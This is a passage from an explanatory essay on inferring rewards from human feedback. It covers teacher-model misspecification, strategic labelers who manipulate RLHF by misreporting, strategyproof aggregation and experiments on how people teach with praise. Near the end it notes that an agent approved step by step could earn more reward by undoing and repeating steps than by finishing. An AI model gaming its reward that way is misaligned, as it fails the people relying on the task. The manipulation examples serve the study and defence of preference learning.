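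The proof also depends on the walker and the robot sharing a payoff. Suppose the walker owns the lawn and wants to keep robots off it, although they are allowed to cross. She takes the pavement every time, which benefits her but harms the robot, so step 2 fails. The ranking therefore does not cover teachers who gain by misreporting, and those cases need a different kind of proof.

### A test with people who were trying to teach

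Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on human demonstrations from an experiment in *Showing versus doing*. Sixty people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, crossed a grid of colored tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colors was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. In the literal condition, they earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they were also told that another person would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. Participants in the pedagogic condition tended to visit several safe colors and to loop back over safe tiles, as if to point them out.

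As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The theory also predicted that the pedagogic robot would do clearly better than the literal one with people who were teaching, but it did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. This happened even though its model used settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match these same demonstrations, which should have helped it. The pedagogic robot did do better than the literal one when simulated humans followed the pedagogic equations exactly.

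So the people in the pedagogic condition weren't teaching exactly as the model assumed. Some may not have been teaching at all, because the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people in the other condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

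Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teacher, the obvious fix, didn't improve its guesses. In this model people mix literal and pedagogic moves, and it fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure model, even when the mix was 99 to 1. Presumably the pure models give almost no probability to a few things that real people do.

A model can predict people's behavior well and still infer the reward badly, because it is scored on predicting everything they do, and much of that has nothing to do with the reward. For example, it might predict very well how people wander around the grid but slightly misjudge how often a teacher steps on orange when orange is safe. It would get a high score for prediction, but that misjudgment would spoil its inferences about the reward.

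Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen with an artificial case. There are two possible objectives, three possible demonstrations and nine observations. The first objective produced demonstration 1 twice and demonstration 2 once. The second produced demonstration 2 twice and demonstration 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A rival swaps the second objective's frequencies for demonstrations 2 and 3, and makes the data as a whole only a quarter as likely. Both models identify the objective with certainty from demonstrations 1 and 3, so only the three cases of demonstration 2 matter. The accurate model rates those 50–50, and gives the right answers a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. The rival rates them one-third to two-thirds, and gets 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. (The product printed in the proof has one factor of 2/3 too many, which looks like a slip.)

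The rival does better here because one error offsets the other: the robot treats the two objectives as equally common, although six of the nine observations came from the second. The case therefore shows that better prediction can accompany worse inference, but not that this explains what went wrong on the colored tiles.

### Language models that read too much into instructions

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the position of the pedagogic robot with a literal human. The models built structures out of colored blocks, following instructions from two speakers who sometimes left out a color or a number. The detail that Pragmatic Pia left out always matched the structure the model had just built, but Literal Lisa's matched in only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions. Everything Lisa says is correct, but the model can't rely on the previous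 structure to fill in what she leaves out.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, rated their confidence after each structure on a scale of 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's were 0.1 lower. Their confidence in complete instructions stayed high with both speakers, so they had identified which instructions were the problem.

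In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took away 5. With Lisa, guessing in the usual way loses 3.3 points on average, while asking first earns 5. With Pia, a guess earns 10 points, and asking first reduces that to 5. The best policy is therefore to question Lisa every time and never question Pia. Over 20 instructions from each speaker, Gemini asked each of them about 12 questions, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. GPT asked almost none and got only 73.1% of structures right, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude. Human participants who asked questions did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered their questions.

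Afterwards the models incorrectly reported that Lisa had left out information more often than Pia. They had detected that she was harder to follow but misidentified the reason.

### How wrong a teacher model can be

A learner can be wrong about more than whether its teacher is literal or pedagogic. The general problem is studied in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function which, if its model of the teacher were right, would produce exactly the behavior it sees. They work out how far the real teacher can differ from the model before that reward function is wrong.

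They use two standards. The lenient one requires only that the inferred reward recommend the same best behavior as the true one. The strict one requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. The three usual teacher models fare very differently:

- *Optimality*, on which the teacher always acts for the best, survives no error at all.
- *Boltzmann rationality*, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any set of actions, does much better. By the lenient standard it survives any teacher who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. By the strict standard it survives only a wrong value of β, the teacher's reliability.
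- *Maximum causal entropy*, on which the teacher seeks reward but also likes to keep her actions varied, survives a wrong weight on variety by the strict standard and nothing else. Skalse and Abate place it between the other two overall.

The gap between the standards matters in practice. Suppose a teacher likes answer A best, then B, then C, but C is nicely formatted, so she picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A Boltzmann learner will rank A first but wrongly rank C above B. This mistake is harmless as long as the system can produce A, but if it can't, it will produce C, the answer she likes least.

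The result on β is reassuring about careless teachers, because halving β halves every inferred gap without changing the order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to learners that choose what to observe, and finds that the teacher's shortfall grows only with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches have little effect. But β has to be the same in every situation. A labeler who gets more careless as answers get longer meets the lenient standard but can fail the strict one.

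All three models fail when the learner assumes the wrong discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a teacher values a prize available now at 5 and a prize five steps away at 8, before a discount of 10% per step. The later prize is worth about 4.7 to her today, so she takes the first one. A learner that assumes she discounts by only 1% per step will conclude that she values the later prize at no more than about 5.3 before the discount.

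Skalse and Abate at first presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that nothing guarantees this. They measure error from 0, where two reward functions rank all behavior identically, to 1. However small the mistake in the discount rate, the error can reach about 0.5, at which point the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. Small changes in the teacher's behavior can do even more damage. A labeler who prefers A by a gap of 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and if a slight habit of clicking the right-hand button brings that down to 49.75%, the learner gets her preference backwards. (She hardly cared, of course. The measure ignores the strength of preferences, so some of the errors it counts as total would cost very little.)

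Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also prove that a tiny error in the teacher model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a contrived teacher. In one example, the teacher picks a number between 0 and 1. If her preferences take one extreme form, she is a billion times more likely than the model expects to pick from a tiny interval around the number the learner observed. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so closely.

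Under a further assumption, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring bound:

$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the teacher model}$$

The error in the teacher model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the teacher gets into. The constant $c$ reflects how sharply her behavior distinguishes one reward from its neighbors. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that an option that loses favor as the reward changes doesn't regain it as the reward changes further. For example, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make a chocolate lover more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails. It could also fail for a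 strategic teacher, who might start to hide a preference once it was strong enough to look suspicious.

Hong and colleagues then tested the bound. In simulated grids, the demonstrators were short-sighted or overestimated their control. In the game Lunar Lander, 10 people tried to land a spacecraft and often crashed short of the pad because they misjudged gravity. The learner's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model of the demonstrators' behavior became more accurate.

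Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions badly, since two functions can be numerically close and recommend opposite behavior. They also object that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. The two sets of results are still compatible. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate's worst cases draw on every possible reward function, and they acknowledge that a narrower set of functions might exclude some of those cases. A reward model for a chatbot has to score any answer to any question, so it is presumably closer to Skalse and Abate's case than to the landing pad.

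Both sides would agree that the default assumption is harmful. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a learner did far worse when it wrongly assumed people were Boltzmann-rational than when it knew how they were irrational. One simulated person planned only a few steps ahead, and so chose a nearby reward over a bigger one that was further away. The learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the bigger one.

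*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers teachers who are still learning the task themselves. A learner can't in general recover such a teacher's preferences by assuming only that she has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks toward zero. She may settle on the best option and reveal nothing about how she ranks the others. Assuming Boltzmann rationality does give guarantees, but a perfectly Boltzmann teacher would already have to know the value of every action, which is an unrealistic assumption for a beginner.

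Standard RLHF has a similar problem, because the Bradley-Terry model can only represent preferences that fit on one scale. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four answers, three of which form a preference cycle: b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94%, and c beats b 64%. Answers a and b share a trait, and the log-odds favor them on average over c and d. Yet their best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are lower on average than those of c and d. More labels wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses the exact preference probabilities.

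### Options that the teacher never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the teacher considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller one beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same problem arises when a labeler reads only the first paragraph of each answer and the learner assumes they read all of it.

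Freedman and colleagues simulated this in grids with patches of lava, and measured regret, the reward that the robot lost by being wrong about the person's options. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so the mistake usually made no difference. They also proved that the expected regret is zero if the person chooses the same thing from her real options as from the ones the robot imagines, and if each combination of the two sets is as likely as its reverse. Swapping the sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so losses and gains cancel on average.

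The robot did worst when it wrongly thought the person could choose the best option, and her real options and the ones it imagined each included some that the other lacked. Mean regret was 2.06 in this case, against 0.23 for the next worst type, although a few extreme results account for much of it (the largest was 24.7). For example, a person might have only two bad routes and take the slightly better one, which is long and crosses a lot of lava. If every alternative the robot imagines is shorter and crosses less lava, it will conclude that she prefers long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a robot that imagines too many options, so that her choice is less likely to look like the worst of them.

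We can't tell from the shopper's purchase alone whether she loves flashy packaging or missed the other packet. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore proposes watching people on tasks where the reward is already known, and training a system to infer reward directly from behavior, without a hand-written teacher model. This relies on people behaving the same way when the reward is unknown. That is probably true of a tired labeler, but not of one who spots the known tasks and takes care only with those.

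## Proofs about teachers who gain by misreporting

A teacher may choose her feedback for what it gets her, by spotting the known tasks and taking care only with those, or by exaggerating to push the finished system her way. Economists were proving results about people like this decades before RLHF existed. Their simplest case is cheap talk, where nobody can check a message and lying carries no direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with the opposite extreme, where people can withhold information but can't lie. Labeling is closer to cheap talk, because it is hard for anyone else to check which of two answers a person really prefers.

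### One teacher and one learner

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an expert will reveal to a listener who acts on the advice but has slightly different goals. Suppose the right level of caution for a chatbot is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the teacher knows the number. The learner chooses a level, and its loss is the square of the difference between that level and the right one. The teacher always wants a level 0.1 higher than the right one, and the learner knows this.

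Exact reports aren't stable here. If the learner believed them, a teacher who knew that the right level was 0.5 would report 0.6. A learner that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the teacher would add 0.2 instead, and so on without end. Crawford and Sobel proved that only rough reports are stable, where the teacher effectively says which of a few intervals contains the right level.

With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, split at 0.3. The teacher says "low" or "high", and the learner picks the middle of that interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A teacher who knows that the right level is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she likes them equally. Below 0.3 she prefers the result of saying "low", and above 0.3 the result of saying "high", so she has no reason to lie. The learner's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

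In general, the split falls at 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it reaches 0 when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or higher, the teacher can convey nothing, and the learner can only pick 0.5 every time, which gives an expected loss of 0.083.

Now take a learner that simply believes every report. The teacher asks for 0.1 more than the right level and gets it, so the loss is always 0.1², or 0.01. That is about a third of the loss of the learner that knew about her bias and allowed for it. (The table lets the scale run a little past 1, so that she can always ask for what she wants.)

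| Teacher's bias | Loss if the learner allows for the bias | Loss if it believes every report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Believing every report amounts to letting the teacher decide. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a boss does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. In this example the limit is a bias of about 0.29. Above that, the learner should ignore the teacher and always pick 0.5.

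Standard RLHF takes labels at face value, so it is closer to delegating than to listening warily, and with one mildly biased labeler that may be sensible. A developer who starts correcting for her bias could even make things worse once she finds out, because she will stop giving precise reports. (A correction that she never noticed would work perfectly.)

Delegating a decision to an expert looks less attractive when she also chooses what to find out. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision herself learns only which action suits her best. If she has to give advice instead, the listener discounts advice based on such information, and in some cases this leads her to gather information that is equally useful to both of them. Labelers face a similar choice about what to find out whenever they decide how much of an answer to read.

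### Ten teachers, an average and a median

A teacher who gets whatever she asks for has no reason to lie about what she wants. But a developer with ten teachers who disagree can't obey them all, and has to combine their reports. Suppose nine of them want a caution level of 0.5 and report it honestly, while the tenth wants 0.7. If the learner averages the reports, an honest report from the tenth gives 0.52. If she reports 2.5 instead, the average is (9 × 0.5 + 2.5)/10 = 0.7, which is the level she wants.

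If reports must lie between 0 and 1, she can't move the average as far, but she still gains by misreporting. She would report 1, which moves the average to 0.55. The other nine could bring it back to 0.5 by each reporting about 0.44, but then all ten reports would be false.

If the learner takes the median instead, the result is 0.5 whatever the tenth teacher reports. More generally, someone who wants a higher result than the median is already counted on the high side, and reporting an even higher number doesn't change that. She could move the median only by reporting a number on the low side, which would move it the wrong way. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. (With an even number of reports, the rule has to pick one of the two middle values. Averaging them would bring back a small reason to exaggerate.)

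Taking the median gives people no reason to misreport because the options lie on one scale and each person wants the result as close as possible to her own point on it. A chatbot's answers differ in many ways at once, so they don't fit on one scale.

### How one labeler can ruin the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in RLHF. Each of *k* labelers has her own reward function, a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as accuracy and brevity, where the weights reflect how much she cares about each. Every labeler gets a fixed set of *n* comparisons. An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her true weights, while a strategic labeler picks false weights and labels as if they were hers. The algorithm then looks for the behavior with the highest social welfare, the average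 of the labelers' rewards.

A labeler with two buttons can't type in 2.5, but she can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than she honestly would. A true gap of 1 implies that she would pick the better answer 73% of the time. If she picks it every time, the fitted gap will be much larger.

One of their examples has two labelers and two features, which can stand for accuracy and brevity. The first labeler cares only about accuracy and the second only about brevity, both with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on each feature, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75, and the first labeler gets a reward of 0.5. If she pretends to dislike brevity, with a weight of −1, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and she gets 0.75. She can manipulate a method that tries to protect the worst-off labeler in the same way,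 because her pretended dislike makes her look badly off under A.

The damage can be far greater if she lies about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose that nine labelers care only about accuracy and the tenth cares only about cheerfulness, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has only accuracy, with a value of 1. Answer B has no accuracy, a cheerfulness of 0.01, and 1.01 units of emoji, which none of them care about. Honest labels give A a total of 9 and B a total of 0.01. But if the tenth labeler labels as if she cared only about emoji, with a weight of 9, B's total becomes 9.09 and it wins. She gains 0.01, while the other nine lose 1 each.

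Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that a single strategic labeler can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The construction depends on the other nine labelers having preferences much milder than the strongest ones the algorithm would let them express. If they exaggerated too, they would easily outvote her.

### Why no algorithm fixes this in general

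In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance is dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favorite. Gibbard later showed that allowing chance adds only lotteries among dictatorships and rules that limit the outcome to two fixed options.

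Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning elections into labeling problems. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each voter becomes a labeler whose reward is 1 for her favorite, slightly less than 1 for her second choice, and almost 0 for everything else. A strategyproof RLHF algorithm would pick a winner in every such election, so it would also be a strategyproof voting rule, and therefore one of the few that exist.

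Those rules can do very badly. Suppose ten labelers have different favorite answers but the same second choice. A lottery among dictators picks one person's favorite, which is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other nine. The shared second choice is worth nearly 1 to everyone, for a total of almost 10. Rules limited to two options don't help, since with enough candidates the shared second choice is unlikely to be one of the two. In general, no strategyproof algorithm can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, however many labels it collects.

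The bound applies to the worst case and gives little information about typical cases. It also covers only algorithms under which teachers can never gain by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats that requirement as too restrictive and instead only limits how much anyone can gain.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues take a similar way out, but they also restrict the kinds of problem that their algorithm has to solve. It has four steps:

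1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own labels, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
3. Rate every way that the system could behave by the lowest value it might have within that range.
4. Choose the behavior with the highest rating.

The third step is the pessimistic one. It guards against behavior that looks good only because there is little data on it.

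The restriction is that the system must be able to adjust each feature independently, so that any level of brevity can go with any level of accuracy. The achievable combinations then form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The teachers in effect vote on each feature separately. If the median weight is positive, the system provides as much of the feature as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible.

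Suppose five labelers give brevity weights of −3, −1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The median is 0.5, so the answers will be short. The labeler at 2 already gets the short answers she wants, and claiming 200 would change nothing. The labeler at −1 would prefer long answers, but the median stays at 0.5 if she claims −100. Only a labeler who prefers short answers could make the answers long, by reporting a negative weight, and she has no reason to do that.

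If the algorithm knew everyone's weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them, and a lie can pay off when the estimates are uncertain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying is at most proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic terms, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the things the system might do. Four times as many labels from each person halve the bound. The comparisons have to cover everything that the system might do, including bad behavior, because a lie could push it in any direction.

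They also bound how far the result falls short of the best possible welfare. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labelers. The other is proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so if the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep that part constant, which is eight times as many labels in total.

The first part arises because the algorithm uses the median while welfare depends on the average. The proof assumes that the two get closer as more labelers join, but this is only true if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose that 80% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10. The average is 1.2 and the median is −1, and adding more labelers won't close the gap. The algorithm would keep removing a feature that is valuable on balance.

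Assuming that the features are independent is also a strong assumption. In the example with two labelers, the only way to get more accuracy was to give up brevity, so the guarantee wouldn't have applied.

### The voting rule inside standard RLHF

Developers who pool everyone's labels are also using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of the votes when people compare it with each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that designers end up using a voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

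Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count gives people a reason to lie. Suppose five labelers compare three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A gets 3 votes against B and 5 against C, for a total of 8. B gets 2 votes against A and 5 against C, for a total of 7, and C gets none.

Now the two who like B claim to prefer C to A. A's total drops to 6 while B's stays at 7, so B ranks first. A still beats B by 3 votes to 2, since nobody changed their vote between those two. The lie works because the Bradley-Terry model puts all the answers on one scale, so losing more votes to C lowers A's overall score.

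A Borda count also depends little on how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. The well-off majority would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are American government aid for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. The chatbot learns to leave it out, although including it would do more good on average.

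Asking people how strongly they feel and averaging their ratings could remedy this, but the same rule rewarded the tenth teacher for reporting 2.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove, however, that no deterministic method can always recover average preferences from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

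Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about pooled labels in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that standard RLHF becomes strategyproof if labelers always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Each label then shows only which answer the labeler prefers, and she can't exaggerate the strength of her preference by picking that answer more often, because she already picks it every time.

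This result doesn't hold in the example with A, B and C, where the labelers were just as consistent but two of them gained by lying, because the finished system behaves differently. In that example it always gives the top-scoring answer. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model it is given the same mix of pairs as in training and chooses between the answers in each pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities. On average, people then fare as they would if the system picked a random labeler for each pair and followed her choice. Lying would sometimes give the two labelers C when they would rather have A, so it would leave them worse off. Real training favors high scores but limits how much the model can change, so real systems probably behave somewhere between these two cases.

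A special case of their result is random dictatorship, a lottery that gives each person some chance of deciding the outcome. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report counts only if the lottery picks her. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can match the lottery's average effects, exactly or as closely as one likes, by varying its responses in the right proportions. The lottery is still terrible in the worst case, because a few people may care intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes, as with the Pell Grants.

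However, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. That is some reason not to give the worst cases too much weight, though some people were still worse off than they would have been if the choices had been random.

### When people have to live with their own choices

A teacher has less reason to lie if her feedback has consequences for her apart from what the learner does with it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game to several people who want different things from one robot. The robot first watches the people do some work themselves, then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs.

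In a second paper on *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a standard learning method is easy to manipulate when the work itself doesn't matter to the person doing it. The method matches the average of what people demonstrate, so a strategic person works out which demonstration would bring that average closest to her own ideal, as the tenth teacher did to arrive at 2.5. A computer can do this calculation quickly even for complicated tasks, so complexity doesn't prevent manipulation.

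Their remedy, which they call a collegial mechanism, is to learn from work that has real consequences for the people who do it. Suppose each option is worth a whole number of points to a person, from 0 to 10. If she picks anything but her favorite in her own work, she loses at least 1 point there. She can gain at most 10 points from the robot's later choice. So if her own work matters more than ten times as much to her as the robot's choice, she can't gain overall by lying, whatever rule the robot uses.

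Smaller consequences also help. For example, three people might vote among three options, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice guarantees her 0.4, so she gains about 0.07 by lying. But if she also has to live with the option she voted for, lying loses her 0.1 there, which outweighs the gain. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this requirement, with equal weight on the group's result and the voter's own choice, cuts the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9.

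Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for such remarks.

The condition is hard to meet, though. In their simulated grid, a strategic person became honest only when her own work mattered about 100 times as much to her as the robot's behavior. A labeler who compares answers to a stranger's question has no personal use for either answer. Someone who chooses between two drafts of her own letter and then sends the one she chose comes much closer to meeting the condition.

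People who work honestly also reveal only what they like best. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value but neither will choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot let each person benefit from an option only once, so that people choose options in order of preference.

### What the proofs assume about labelers

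Lying successfully in these examples requires a lot of knowledge. The labeler who pretended to care about emoji had to know how the algorithm combined labels, which features it used and roughly what the other nine wanted. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' simulations, whether a person did best by being honest or by misleading the robot depended on her partner. Someone who lies without knowing what the others want could easily make things worse for herself. Under a strategyproof rule, by contrast, honesty is a labeler's best choice however much or little she knows about the others.

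All of these results also assume that labelers care how the finished system behaves. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out money, and consider the payment schemes that other researchers have designed to reward honesty often impractical. A contractor who will never use the chatbot may care only about finishing quickly. The median gives her no reason to lie or to read the answers. Only evidence from labeling work can show how common each motive is.

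The welfare results also assume that the labelers' own preferences are the right target. This assumption fits Coyne's authority model but not the extension model, in which labelers apply the developers' judgment.

Finally, strategyproofness protects only against people who lie one at a time. Suppose that three labelers vote by median on two features, each of which the system can set to 1 or −1. Their weights are (5, −1), (−1, 5) and (−1, −1). Both medians are −1, so the system sets both features to −1, and the first two labelers get −4 each. If those two agree to report a positive weight for each other's favorite feature, both medians become positive and they get 4 each, while the third drops from 2 to −2. The deal raises the total because the median doesn't reflect how strongly the first two feel. If their weights of 5 were 1.5 instead, the deal would still benefit them but would lower the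 total.

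## Experiments on how people try to steer a learner

Proofs about misreporting concern teachers who want something that other people don't, but people also choose feedback for its effect on the learner when nobody's interests conflict. In experiments, most people asked to train a virtual dog or a simulated robot want it to succeed, and they use praise and punishment to tell it things that a standard learning algorithm can't interpret.

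### Praise as a message

Suppose a dog owner wants Fido to walk up the path to the house and stay out of the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step toward the house. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of what she is doing. In the first, the biscuit is reinforcement. Fido likes biscuits, so he will do whatever earns him the most. In the second, the biscuit is communication. Fido takes it as a sign that the step was right and works out from this what she wants.

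Both accounts predict the same feedback when there is only one choice to make, but they can differ when the learner can go back and start again. Say the path has two tiles, A and B, and then the house. The owner gives a biscuit for the step from A to B, another for the step from B into the house, and nothing for the step from B back to A. If Fido goes straight in, he gets two biscuits. If he has ten steps, he can walk back and forth between A and B and go in on the last one, for a total of six biscuits.

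Without a limit on steps, he may never go in at all. Suppose that each step of delay makes a biscuit worth 10% less to him. From B, going in is worth 1. Pacing forever is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots \approx 4.7$$

Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. The owner can break it by giving biscuits only at the door, or by punishing each step back as much as she rewards each step forward.

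A learner that treats biscuits as messages doesn't have this problem. It starts by considering every behavior the owner might be trying to teach, and uses Bayes' rule to favor the ones that fit her feedback. Ten biscuits for going from A to B only make the learner more certain that it should go to B from A.

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of garden tiles to find out which kind of learner people teach for. The path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were flowerbeds. Participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

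In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk each graded 24 single steps by 24 different dogs, which covered every possible move. On average, their feedback added up to +1.20 for a six-step loop that follows most of the path, cuts down through the flowerbeds and returns to the start. A shock might hurt a dog more than a treat pleases it, so the researchers also asked participants which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would accept. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that a dog could exploit by going in circles or pacing. Another 80 people produced almost the same result whether the slider offered only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, or only verbal ones.

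People might still withdraw the praise once the dog had learned the route. In a second experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight "days". They thought it was responding to them, but the researchers had scripted its moves to improve whatever anyone did. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop and earned +0.67. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days first, the loop earned only +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence for the reinforcement account, because a teacher who wanted to remove the loop would have to reduce the praise. But she would have no reason to wait so long, and even then people kept rewarding the correct steps.

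The third experiment used dogs that really learned. In three versions with 180 people each, participants trained one of six algorithms, four of which maximized reward and two of which treated feedback as a message. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as a message reliably went into the house. Simulated teachers who used rewards as incentives succeeded with all six algorithms, so the reward maximizers could learn the task. Participants watched their dogs pace up and down but didn't reduce the rewards that kept the dogs pacing. In one version the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet, and people taught him in the same way.

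These experiments are stronger evidence against the reinforcement account than for any particular version of the communication account. In the first, 15 people graded each step as right or wrong, which Ho and colleagues had expected, but 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backward. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't misunderstood the goal. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the direction for later. A learner that took each reward to mean "that was the correct move" would also misread these people.

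The earlier *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports the same averages for 39 and 37 participants. The participants are evidently the same people in both papers, so the papers don't count as independent confirmation. The earlier paper adds that only one of the 39 gave feedback suited to a dog that maximizes reward.

People may teach this way because it works on other people. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. He keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, because he has come to like them for themselves and not only for the praise.

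Standard RLHF for chatbots is mostly safe from the loop, because a labeler judges a complete answer once and the chatbot can't go back to collect the reward again. The risk is greater for an AI agent that gets approval for each of many steps. If its total reward is the sum of those approvals, the agent can get more by undoing and repeating a step than by finishing the task.

### Rewards for actions not yet taken

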